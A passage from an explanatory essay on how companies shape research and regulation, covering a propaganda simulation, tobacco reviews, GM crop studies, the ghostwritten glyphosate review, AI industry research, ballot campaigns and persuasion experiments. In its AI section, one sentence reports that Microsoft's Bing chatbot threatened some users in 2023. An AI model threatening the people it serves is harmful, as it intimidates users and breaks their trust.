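Ten scientists each test a new treatment on ten patients, and their successes number 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8, or 60 in 100. A policymaker starts out 25 percent sure that the new treatment is better, which is odds of 1 to 3. Each success multiplies those odds by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Seeing all ten studies therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5^20, about 3,300, and leaves the policymaker 99.9 percent sure. If a propagandist passes on only the studies with 3 and 4 successes, those results multiply the original odds by 1.5^−6, about 0.09, and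 the policymaker's confidence falls to 3 percent. Also hearing directly from one scientist with a typical result of 6 successes raises it only to 6 percent.

More contact with scientists protects policymakers. In this example, each study that policymakers hear about directly from scientists adds 2 to the exponent on average, while the propagandist's selection subtracts about 0.47 on average for each study done anywhere in the field. Policymakers who listen to fewer than about a quarter of the scientists will therefore usually drift towards the wrong answer, even as the scientists converge on the right one.

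Study size matters a great deal because chance affects the results of small studies more. The table shows what to expect if scientists divide the same 1,000 patients into studies of different sizes.

| Patients per study | Number of studies | Chance that a study shows success in half its patients or fewer | Expected number of such studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 20 | 50 | 24% | 12 |
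| 50 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 3% | 0.3 |

In the model, a study in which the treatment succeeds in exactly half the patients would not change a policymaker's mind, though a company could still present it as showing no benefit. If only results below one half count, a ten-patient study has about a 17 percent chance of producing one, and a hundred-patient study about a 2 percent chance. Whether or not results of exactly one half count, many small honest studies give a company far more results it can use to raise doubt than a few large ones do.

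A propagandist can also pay for research and publish only the results that suit them. Suppose a treatment works for about 60% of patients and there is money to test 1,000. The most misleading plan is to run 1,000 studies of one patient each. The treatment will fail in about 400 of them, and someone who reads only those will think it never works. A single study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour the treatment, leaving the propagandist with no unfavourable result to publish. No journal would print one-patient studies, but Weatherall and colleagues found that, at more realistic sizes too, splitting the patients into smaller studies makes selective publication more misleading.

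Some of their other results are less obvious. Extra scientists can make policymakers' beliefs worse if the policymakers still listen to the same number of them, because a bigger field produces more stray results for the propagandist to pass on. A long scientific debate also makes those beliefs worse when the propagandist has the upper hand. A journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result from each side in every round makes policymakers slower to accept the better treatment. US broadcasters had to follow a fairness rule of this kind from 1949 to 1987. It put anti-smoking messages on television in 1967, but the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that the tobacco industry also used it to demand publicity for its own science.

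The simulated policymakers are more naive than a good regulator. They take each study at face value, never ask why it reached them, and may count it twice if both a scientist and the propagandist share it. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but could still mislead the policymakers. A regulator who obtained every trial and pooled the results would be hard to mislead. The simulation shows that selective sharing could have misled lawmakers about smoking, but not how much it did.

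### Reviews of passive smoking

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995 to test whether their conclusions were associated with authors' industry ties. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of them.

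BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that 94 percent of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry found no harm. Of the other 75 reviews, 10, or 13 percent, found no harm. Three-quarters of all the reviews did not disclose who had paid for them, so readers could rarely have allowed for the difference.

After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were still 88 times higher for authors with industry ties. The exact figure is uncertain, mainly because so few authors with ties found harm. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 16 to 477, but even the lowest value is very large.

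Companies may give money to researchers who already agree with them, which could explain this association without any misconduct by the researchers. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. For example, drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. The money helped many of these scientists become leaders in their field, and nobody had to ask them to change a result. Barnes and Bero's figures cannot show whether researchers held their opinions before they received the money.

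Other records show that tobacco companies started studies themselves, as well as picking sympathetic scientists. A Japanese study reported in 1981 that the non-smoking wives of heavy smokers had up to twice the usual risk of lung cancer. Hong and Bero, in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, document the industry's attempts to refute it by producing a credible rival study. R.J. Reynolds also started the 16 Cities Study, and kept substantial control of it, as part of the industry's plan to block a federal standard on smoke at work. Even accurate measurements could have misled in that study because, according to Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, it combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home.

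*Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes a review, paid for by the tobacco industry, whose conclusions about secondhand smoke changed in the industry's favour. Other estimates put the odds of sudden infant death at 1.4 to 5.1 times higher for babies exposed to smoke. Defenders of industry grants argue that academic authors keep the final say over what they publish, but that did little to protect this review's conclusions.

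The tobacco companies therefore both chose their researchers and influenced the results. How much each practice contributed to Barnes and Bero's figures is unknown. The answer matters for judging the scientists, most of whom may have been sincere, but it matters less to a regulator. If companies finance one side of an honest disagreement, that side will publish more than its share, and a regulator who counts papers will be misled.

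### Funding and results in research on modified crops

Research on genetically modified crops shows a weaker pattern. Johan Diels and colleagues (2011) examined 94 articles on the health risks or nutritional value of modified products. Articles with an author who worked for the industry were much more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Industry funding without such an author showed no significant association with the results.

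In *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies* (2016), Thomas Guillemaud, Eric Lombaert and Denis Bourguet examined 672 articles on how well, and for how long, the insecticide works in crops that make their own. About 40 percent of the articles had a conflict of interest, and these reported results that favoured the companies 50 percent more often than the others did. In Barnes and Bero's study, reviewers with industry ties found passive smoking harmless about seven times as often as the rest.

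Selection could also produce this result. Companies usually drop weak products early, so the crops their scientists write about have already passed internal tests and should do well. Neither study could fully separate this effect from bias. As the previous section described, publicly funded feeding trials and national health records support the companies' findings on safety. A funding effect is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it does not predict what that evidence will show.

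### The ghostwritten review of glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient of Roundup, the weedkiller that Monsanto sold alongside crops modified to survive it. In 2000 the scientists Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro concluded in a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". They thanked Monsanto's scientists in the acknowledgements for "significant contributions" to parts of the work but did not list them as authors (acknowledgements reproduced in Nestle, 2026, *Journal retracts paper exonerating glyphosate (Roundup) from any harm to humans*).

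In 2017 a lawsuit by people who blamed glyphosate for their cancer made Monsanto's emails public. In one, an employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having Monsanto write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that Monsanto's part "did not rise to the level of authorship", as Undark (2026) reports. Williams's college found no evidence in 2017 that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting. But the email is more convincing than Bayer's denial or the college's finding, because the employee was describing company practice in private and had no apparent reason to exaggerate.

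Oreskes and Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, traced the review's later influence in *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper* (2025) and summarised their findings in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). The review was among the most-cited 0.1 percent of academic papers on glyphosate, and most papers that cited it gave no indication of its origins, even after 2017. Health agencies in the United States and New Zealand also cited it without a warning. Several Wikipedia editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors kept it out. Wikipedia's editors justified citing the paper by saying that a peer-reviewed journal had published it and never retracted it.

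Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review in July 2025. Martin van den Berg, one of its chief editors, told Retraction Watch that this was the first complaint to reach him. The journal retracted the review that November. Van den Berg cited the apparent role of Monsanto employees as unnamed co-writers, possible undisclosed payments to the authors, and the review's reliance on Monsanto's own unpublished studies for its conclusion about cancer.

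Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, demand that the journal reverse the retraction. The 66 signatories point out that the retraction notice identifies no scientific error. They say that the unpublished studies missing from the review belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto had no right to share them. They add that regulators who later saw all the studies reached similar conclusions. Several signatories work for chemical companies or their consultants. Kaurov and Oreskes had a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which the editorial links to campaigns against industry.

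The editorial makes a good point about the missing studies, and the review's conclusion may well be right. But readers use a review because they expect its authors to have judged independently which studies deserve weight. If the manufacturer secretly made that judgement, the review misled them even if every sentence in it was true. Retraction was therefore reasonable, but it is not evidence about whether glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, while the EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people.

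In 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis began investigating one of the later reviews that the editorial relies on, from 2015, and another from 2013, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). The 2015 paper openly listed a Monsanto employee as an author, and its lead author, Helmut Greim, signed the editorial. David Kirkland, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, denies that Monsanto ghostwrote it, but an EPA memo suggests otherwise. SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026) summarises a Mother Jones report that the agency had known about the ghostwriting for nearly a decade, told nobody and went on using the paper.

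It is much less certain that the 2000 review changed any regulator's decision. In Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, the toxicologist Ian Shaw says the review influenced a 2016 assessment that cited it, written for New Zealand's environmental regulator. Melanie Kah, an environmental scientist, says regulators draw on hundreds of experiments and the retraction probably makes little difference to current decisions. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have altered its assessment. Citations show how widely a paper spread, but a regulator with access to the underlying studies might have reached the same conclusion without it.

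Monsanto also tried to remove research it disliked. *Suborning science for profit*, which draws on the same kind of lawsuit documents, describes the company's efforts to organise campaigns to have journal articles retracted and to influence editors. In the simulation by Weatherall and colleagues, the propagandist could promote convenient results but could not remove the others from circulation.

### Companies' influence on AI research

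AI companies do much of the research on their own products. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The companies also control much of the information that outsiders would need to check their work. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it.

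Casper and colleagues object to the demand that governments wait for strong evidence before regulating AI. They argue that the existing evidence is skewed because companies disclose what suits them and researchers study easily measured harms more than others. Some rules would reveal new evidence, so governments that require strong evidence before adopting even those rules may never get it. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used similar calls for more research to delay action.

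There is also a serious case for the evidence standard. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 partly because it lacked empirical evidence, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no past data exist for calculating the odds of disaster from advanced AI. The history of gene splicing partly supports the standard, since the feared epidemics never came. It also supports Casper and colleagues, because the research that reassured biologists took place under interim precautions. If the danger turns out to be small, rules that require companies to record and report problems cost much less than a ban, so it makes sense to ask for less evidence before adopting them.

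The comparison with tobacco is weaker. Casper and colleagues print quotations about smoking, climate change and AI side by side, with the subjects blanked out, to show how alike they sound. But a doctor who honestly found the evidence on smoking thin in 1965 would have used the same words as a lobbyist who knew it was strong. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) had 17 authors, and Casper and colleagues found that 5 of them had company affiliations that the article did not list. The five included Meta's vice president for AI research and founders of several AI firms. The article should have disclosed these affiliations. Still, it also favoured incident reporting and a registry, which a group trying to delay regulation would have had little reason to include.

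Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who include Cailin O'Connor from the team behind the simulation, take most of their examples from social media. One is how strictly researchers test whether a result could be due to chance. When Meta's researchers studied benefits to users' well-being, they accepted findings with a probability value (p) below 0.1, a lenient standard. A joint project by Meta and academics on possible harms around the 2020 US election applied a much stricter one. People who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6 percent less, with p = 0.015. After the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested, p rose to 0.076, and they called the result not significant.

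The stricter standard was good practice, since a project that tests many outcomes will find some differences by chance. But using a looser standard for benefits than for harms makes benefits easier to establish, even when nobody falsifies anything. The two studies had different purposes and teams, though, so the difference in standards may not have been planned.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compared Meta's list of more than a thousand grant and fellowship recipients with a database of academic papers, and found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. Bak-Coleman's team suspects widespread failure to disclose, mainly because of lax habits in the field. The gap is suggestive but hard to interpret, because one figure counts people and the other counts papers, and some recipients may have published nothing relevant.

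No known study has compared the conclusions of company-funded and independent research on the same AI risk, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking, though the examples from social media give good reason to expect a funding effect. Such a study would be harder to do for AI because the comparison group without company ties would be small. Abdalla and Abdalla found in a 2020 survey, cited by Casper and colleagues, that a large majority of the academic computer scientists they examined had at some time worked for big technology companies or taken their money. Researchers also choose employers partly by how dangerous they think AI is, which could account for much of any difference in their conclusions. Review articles would be the best place to start, since they rely mainly on published studies and less on data that only the companies hold.

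## Ballot votes, polls and experiments on persuasion

Companies that oppose a ballot measure have to persuade voters instead of a legislative committee, and the result is a vote count. These campaigns therefore provide some of the best evidence on whether industry advertising changes minds.

### California's nuclear vote of 1976

Proposition 15, on the California ballot in June 1976, would have cut the output of existing nuclear plants in stages and blocked new ones unless the federal limit on accident liability was removed and the legislature declared, by a two-thirds vote, that safety systems worked and waste could be stored safely. Utilities and reactor makers spent roughly three times as much as the measure's supporters. According to *California's Proposition 15*, an article in a utility-industry journal, they stressed higher costs, lost jobs and worse alternatives, while the campaign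 for the measure seemed weakly managed and inconsistent. ELR's *Fallout From the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) reported that voters rejected the measure two to one.

The industry may not have needed to persuade many voters to get this lopsided result. Hensler and Hensler (1979), in *Evaluating nuclear power*, surveyed the same sample of Californians twice for the research institute RAND. Most knew very little about nuclear plants, and their knowledge was almost unrelated to whether they favoured them. Opponents were chiefly people who thought the plants risky, and the belief most closely tied to a person's overall view was whether radioactive waste would harm future generations. RAND concluded that two-thirds of the public supported nuclear development up to 1978 and that people voted accordingly. If so, the campaign mostly confirmed what voters already thought. The weak link between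 knowledge and support also counts against the industry's common hope that better-informed citizens would become supporters.

Days before the vote, the legislature passed three milder laws, probably to head off something harsher. They gave people worried about waste a reason to reject the stricter measure. One of the laws prohibits new reactors until the state's energy commission finds that an approved way to dispose of high-level waste exists. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. The industry won the vote, but the law stopped new plants anyway. The United States still has no permanent repository for this waste, and no company has started building a nuclear plant in California since.

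Six other states rejected similar measures that November. Later results were more mixed. Montana adopted restrictions in 1978, and Oregon did so in 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Three votes on food labels

Between 2012 and 2014, voters in California, Washington and Oregon voted on measures to require labels on genetically modified food. Biotechnology and food companies outspent the supporters each time, and each measure narrowly lost. The table also includes two California votes on cigarette taxes.

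| Measure | Raised in favour | Raised against | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Proposition 37, food labels (2012) | $9 to 11 million | $45 million | 48.6% |
| Washington Initiative 522, food labels (2013) | $8 million | $22 million | 48.9% |
| Oregon Measure 92, food labels (2014) | $9 million | $21 million | 49.97% |
| California Proposition 29, cigarette tax (June 2012) | $12 million | $47 million | 49.8% |
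| California Proposition 56, cigarette tax (2016) | $35 million | $71 million | 64% |

The campaign finance figures for California and Washington come mainly from Ballotpedia's *The Tuesday Count* (2013), which lists Monsanto ($5.4 million) and DuPont ($3.9 million) as the largest donors against the Washington measure. The Oregon figures come from a trade article, *Oregon GMO Labeling Bill Defeated by 837 Votes in Election Recount* (2015), and are consistent with supporters' complaint, reported in Cooper's *Oregon GMO labeling proponents concede defeat* (2014), that opponents had outspent them by more than $12 million.

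In California and Washington, support fell quickly once the advertising began. Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 37 is in dead heat amid ad blitz* describes a poll in which support in California dropped from 61 to 44 percent within a month and opposition rose from 25 to 42 percent, while the share of undecided voters stayed at 14 percent. One pollster called the decline in California "a great example of the power of advertising" in Los Angeles Times' *Support for Proposition 37 is slipping, poll finds*. In Washington, the measure's lead shrank from 45 points to 4 in five weeks, and eight in ten people polled had seen advertisements about it in the previous week, according to Food Engineering's *Washington GMO initiative down to the wire after support drops*.

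Falling polls are weak evidence for that explanation, although the timing fits it. Support for ballot measures often fades before election day even when nobody spends much against them. In early polls, people who have given the subject little thought say whether they like an idea, in this case knowing what is in their food. By November, voters are judging a particular law, with its exemptions, costs and provisions for lawsuits, and unsure voters tend to vote to keep things as they are.

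Party loyalty also limited what either side could achieve. Bovay and Alston (2016), in *GM Labeling Regulation by Plebiscite*, found that support for Democrats and their platforms largely predicted how each California precinct voted on Proposition 37. Their model implied that a similar measure would win a majority in only three states and the District of Columbia. Advertising could still have decided the result by shifting every precinct a few points, because a comparison of precincts would not detect a uniform shift.

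### What the labelling advertisements changed

McFadden and Lusk (2013), in *Effects of Cost and Campaign Advertising on Support for California's Proposition 37*, tested the advertisements directly. Five weeks before the election, they asked 1,003 Californians in an online survey how they would vote. They later showed each person one of the two television advertisements then available, chosen at random, and asked again. The advertisement against the measure attacked its exemptions as loopholes. The one in favour reminded viewers of the tobacco industry's deceptions and suggested that Monsanto deserved no more trust.

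| Advertisement shown | Yes before | Switched to No | Switched to Yes | Yes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the measure | 375 of 503 (74.5%) | 95 | 16 | 296 (58.8%) |
| For the measure | 381 of 500 (76.2%) | 38 | 36 | 379 (75.8%) |

Between the two votes, the survey also asked respondents whether they would still vote Yes if labels raised food prices. That question could have put some of them off, but it cannot explain the difference between the groups, because both answered it and support changed only in the group that saw the opposing advertisement. The result is good evidence that this advertisement worked, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence about the election, because nobody in the survey had to weigh the two sides' messages over several weeks. A majority of those who saw the advertisement still favoured the measure afterwards.

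Early support fell sharply when people were asked about higher prices. Of the 756 people who initially intended to vote Yes, only 388 would still have done so at the price rise they were given, a random figure from 5 to 25 percent. Even at the smaller increases, more than 30 percent dropped out. The companies' claim that labels would make groceries more expensive was therefore well chosen, whether or not it was accurate.

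Campaigns could change votes on a label without changing beliefs about the food. Lusk, in *How Votes on GMO Labeling Change Concern for GMOs*, used a monthly national survey to compare people in Oregon and Colorado, which both voted on labels in 2014, with people elsewhere, before, during and after the campaigns. People in the two states reported hearing more about modified food during the campaign, but their concern about it as a health hazard did not change significantly. With only 172 respondents there in the campaign months, the survey could have missed a small change. Lusk attributes the result to the advertisements, many of which were about matters such as "paydays for lawyers" and contained little about the technology. Savell and colleagues found that the tobacco industry had likewise moved from disputing the harm of smoking to disputing the merits of proposed rules.

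### The cigarette tax votes

Proposition 29 would have added a dollar to California's tax on a pack of cigarettes, mostly to pay for research on cancer and other diseases. The Public Policy Institute of California found 67 percent of likely voters in favour in March 2012 and 53 percent in May. The tobacco companies campaigned less on smoking than on the prospect of a new bureaucracy and the chance that the research money would leave the state. In June the measure lost by fewer than 30,000 votes out of more than five million.

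Four years later the companies spent about 50% more against Proposition 56, which raised the tax by two dollars. They outspent its supporters by two to one and still lost by a wide margin. The supporters had nearly three times as much money as in 2012, much of it from hospitals and doctors, who stood to gain because most of the revenue would go to health care for people on low incomes. The vote also coincided with a presidential election, when more Democrats and young people turn out. The two votes alone are not enough to tell which of these changes mattered most.

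Tobacco companies later gained almost two more years of sales from a campaign in California, although they lost the vote. In August 2020 the state banned the sale of most flavoured tobacco from January 2021. The companies paid for a petition to put the ban to a referendum. Under state law, they only had to persuade enough people to sign it to suspend the ban until the vote. In November 2022, 63 percent voted to keep the ban, and it took effect that December.

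### Measuring the effect of spending

For decades most political scientists thought that money could help defeat a ballot measure but did little to pass one. This is hard to test because campaigns decide how much to spend partly by how well they expect to do. Supporters may spend more when they are in trouble than when they are far ahead, so a simple comparison of spending and results could suggest that spending in favour is useless or even harmful, even if it helps.

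Stratmann (2006), in *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?*, studied television advertising on California ballot measures from 2000 to 2004. After accounting for each measure's overall popularity and each television market's general leanings, the study found that measures did better where their supporters advertised more. Supporters' advertising was at least as effective as opponents'.

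John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser reached a similar conclusion in *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), a study of California measures from 1976 to 2004. They used instrumental variables, a technique that isolates the part of spending explained by outside factors unrelated to a measure's prospects. Spending on each side had a strong effect, in opposite directions. They also checked the result against early polls for some of the measures, which estimated each one's popularity before the campaigns.

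More recent data suggest that each advertisement has a small effect. In a preliminary draft, *Ballot measures, political advertising and contribution caps*, Aspuru and Navarro (2023) examined the 50 measures with the most television advertising from 2010 to 2020. Some counties receive their television from a neighbouring state, where campaigns have little reason to buy time, so their residents see fewer advertisements than people just across the county line. This difference comes from how broadcasters drew their markets, not from local politics. A side that ran 1,000 more advertisements than its opponents gained about 0.8 points in the gap between Yes and No in the full sample, and about 1.1 points among the border counties.

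According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 92, Mandatory Labeling of GMOs Initiative (2014)*, Oregon's labelling measure lost the recount by 837 votes out of 1.5 million, a gap of 0.06 points. If the averages above held there, an advantage of fewer than 100 advertisements in each market would have been enough to decide the result. A side with twice as much money would almost certainly have had that advantage, so the companies' spending probably defeated the measure. But with a margin this small, other things could also have decided it, such as the 4,600 ballots that officials rejected over signatures. The effect of spending on the labelling votes in California and Washington is less clear. Closing the gaps of 2.8 and 2.2 points would have taken an advantage of roughly 2,000 to 3,700 advertisements per market. An advantage that large is plausible for campaigns of this size, but the estimate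 assumes that each additional advertisement works as well as the first, even after thousands have aired.

Rogers and Middleton (2012), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, ran the best test because they randomized which precincts received the campaign's messages. In 2008 Defend Oregon, a political committee, planned to mail voting guides to most households in the state, recommending Yes on four of that year's twelve measures and No on the other eight. Rogers and Middleton selected 700 small and medium-sized precincts, randomly chose 200 of them to get no guides, and compared the official results between the two groups.

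The guides moved the margin by 2.5 to 6 points in the intended direction on ten of the twelve measures. Two of those had lost by 2.2 points and 1 point, so they would probably have passed without the guides. The two measures that the guides did not affect were uncontested, and few households received a guide that mentioned them. Turnout stayed the same, and people were no more likely to fill in the whole ballot, so the guides must have changed how people voted. They cost very little for each vote they added to the margin:

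cost per vote = (cost per household × share of households targeted) ÷ (average effect × number of measures)

The mail cost about $1.80 per vote changed, assuming $0.90 of mail for each targeted household, 85 percent of households targeted, and an average effect of 3.5 points across twelve measures.

Defend Oregon was not an industry group, and its partners were politically progressive, but seven donors provided 80 percent of its budget. Most of the guides looked factual and non-partisan, and Oregonians vote by post, so many could fill in the ballot with a guide beside them. An advertisement that obviously comes from a company might persuade fewer people. But the experiment does settle an older dispute by showing that a campaign with a few rich backers can change the outcome of a vote on a law, in either direction.

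Voters are probably unusually easy to persuade on ballot measures. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled field experiments on American campaigns and found that, on average, persuasion did not change which candidate people chose in general elections. The exceptions included ballot measures and primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels. Evidence from ballot measures is therefore a poor guide to contests such as the 2026 congressional races, in which the AI industry spent heavily.

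### Vermont's label and the federal law

Vermont's legislature passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food, to take effect on 1 July 2016. There was no public vote, so the food companies could not defeat the law with advertising. Their trade association, the Grocery Manufacturers Association, sued but failed to persuade a judge to suspend it. The association also asked Congress to bar state labelling laws, arguing that differing state rules would raise costs for everyone. In 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill to do this and keep labelling voluntary, but it failed in the Senate in March 2016. Campbell Soup had already announced in January that it would label its products nationwide. General Mills did the same two days after the Senate vote, because separate packaging for a state of about 600,000 people would have been costly.

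Congress then passed a compromise, the National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard, which President Obama signed on 29 July 2016. It overrode Vermont's law, which had taken effect four weeks earlier, and required disclosure nationwide, but let companies choose between words, a symbol and a digital code that shoppers would have to scan with a phone. The Department of Agriculture wrote the detailed rules in 2018 and made them compulsory from January 2022. The rules used the unfamiliar word "bioengineered" and exempted highly refined ingredients, such as sugar and oil from modified crops, if no altered genetic material could be detected in them.

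The companies had preferred no compulsory label, so the national standard was a partial defeat for them. It also preempted Vermont's law, so Vermonters lost plain words on the package and waited more than five years for a weaker requirement. People in most other states gained a disclosure they might never have had. How much they gained depends on what the food companies would otherwise have done. If Vermont's law had stood, several would have printed its wording on packages across the country, and shoppers everywhere would have had a clearer label sooner. The national standard could instead have used Vermont's wording.

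Courts have since rejected parts of the department's rules. A study the department commissioned before writing them found that most shoppers had technical trouble with the digital codes. In 2022 a federal judge in California ruled that the department had acted unlawfully by responding with a text-message option instead of a form of disclosure that shoppers could easily use. The judge left the rule in place while the department reconsidered it. In October 2025 an appeals court also held that the department had been wrong to exempt highly refined foods as a class.

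The companies spent close to $90 million to defeat labeling rules in three states, but the labels might have helped them. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk, in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (2018), found that opposition to modified food fell by 19 percent in Vermont, compared with the rest of the country, after labels appeared there. This agrees with the belief of Monsanto's executives in 1986 that visible oversight would reassure people.

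### Experiments on manufactured doubt

Ballot campaigns test arguments about a rule, which is different from testing whether manufactured doubt about a hazard works. Most experiments on manufactured doubt concern climate change or vaccines.

In an experiment by Charles Cho and colleagues (2011), people who read websites modelled on industry-backed front groups became less certain about the causes of global warming than people who read websites modelled on genuine campaign groups. Honest journalism can also spread doubt. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) gave students news articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Students whose article presented both sides as equals were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that experts disagreed, than those who read only that there was no link. Derek Koehler (2016) showed participants how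 many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with a statement. Even with these numbers, those who also read one comment from each side were less able to tell near-unanimous questions from disputed ones.

These experiments support the simulation by Weatherall and colleagues, in which a journalist who reported one result from each side slowed policymakers down. They also make it more plausible that the tobacco companies' insistence on a "controversy" misled people. But the effects are mostly modest, and researchers usually measure them minutes after people finish reading. Advertising effects also fade quickly. When Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) randomly varied when and where a candidate for governor of Texas advertised on television, they found large gains in support that mostly disappeared within about a week. A company fighting a ballot measure needs to advertise only until election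 day, but one trying to keep a hazard in doubt has to keep paying for years, as the cigarette makers did.

Warning people about misleading claims before they see them offers some protection. Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017) told Americans that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, which raised people's estimates of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. The gain disappeared among those who also saw a well-known petition with thousands of supposed scientific signatories. People who were warned before seeing the petition that some groups try to mislead the public about the agreement kept about a third of the gain. Those who also learned what was wrong with the petition, such as that some signatures were fake, kept about two-thirds.

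People can learn to recognise a persuasion technique in one industry and resist it in another. John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker (2017) explained the use of fake experts to some participants with an old cigarette advertisement that claimed the support of thousands of doctors. The climate petition these participants saw later did not lower their estimate of scientific agreement, although the warning had not mentioned climate change. Such warnings may also make people suspicious of honest dissent, since a minority of genuine experts can look much like fake ones.

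### Disclosing who paid

Companies sometimes behave as though disclosure would hurt them. After consumers criticised the firms that had paid for the campaign against Proposition 37, the Grocery Manufacturers Association collected money from its members and gave it, under its own name, to the campaign against Washington's ballot measure. According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, its stated aim was to "shield individual companies from public disclosure and possible criticism". The association registered as a political committee and named the donors only in October 2013, when the state's attorney general threatened to sue. By late October it had raised $11 million, half of the opposition's money. The state sued anyway. The measure lost by 38,000 votes, and a court later imposed an $18 million penalty on the association. The association appealed, and Justia's *Washington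 v. Grocery Mfrs. Ass'n (Majority and Dissent)* summarises the dispute over whether a fine could depend on the amount hidden. After eight years of litigation, the association paid $9 million and apologised, according to the Attorney General's office.

Experiments suggest that the association had some reason to hide its donors. Michael Pfau and colleagues (2007) found that messages from corporate front groups persuaded people when the sponsor was hidden, but that exposing the sponsor reduced the effect and damaged the company's image. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the trials' quality and stated funder. Doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when the stated funder was a company as when it was the National Institutes of Health. Company funding reduced their willingness about as much for rigorous trials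 as for poor ones.

Disclosure can also backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt that the warning excused them. The estimators who heard the disclosure allowed for the bias, but not enough, and their estimates were less accurate than those of people who heard no disclosure.

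The experiments support disclosure as a defence against front groups, whose influence depends on looking independent. Disclosure helps less with research that companies openly present as their own, because readers cannot judge from a funding statement whether a study is sound. Regulators do better to ask for the data, as the glyphosate dispute also suggests.

### Arguments against AI rules

Opponents of AI regulation most often warn that rules would help China win a technological race, or that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 is known to have tested whether hearing either argument reduces people's support for AI safety rules. Researchers have run related experiments on warnings about human extinction, but those messages raise alarm about AI instead of opposing regulation.

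Opinion polls only partly fill the gap. In a Gallup survey of spring 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition with China, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing the technology more slowly. The answer is more informative than most because the question mentioned a drawback. But 66 percent of Washington voters favoured food labels two months before they rejected them, and Gallup didn't specify how much slower development would be. McFadden and Lusk's respondents gave up their support fastest when they were given a specific increase in their own grocery bills.

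The argument against a patchwork of state laws may matter more to legislators than to the public. Food companies won Congress over with it in the 2016 labelling dispute, but they did not rely on it in the ballot campaigns, where they talked about loopholes, lawyers and prices. Researchers could test this with the design that McFadden and Lusk used. They would show a random half of a sample a real industry advertisement against an actual AI bill and the other half one in its favour, then ask for their views straight away and again a few weeks later to see how much of the change had lasted.

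## Why rules came early in some countries and late in others

Cigarette makers, reactor builders and seed companies took much the same products and arguments from country to country, but governments responded at very different speeds. Comparing countries helps show what decides the outcome when campaigns are similar.

### Cigarette advertising

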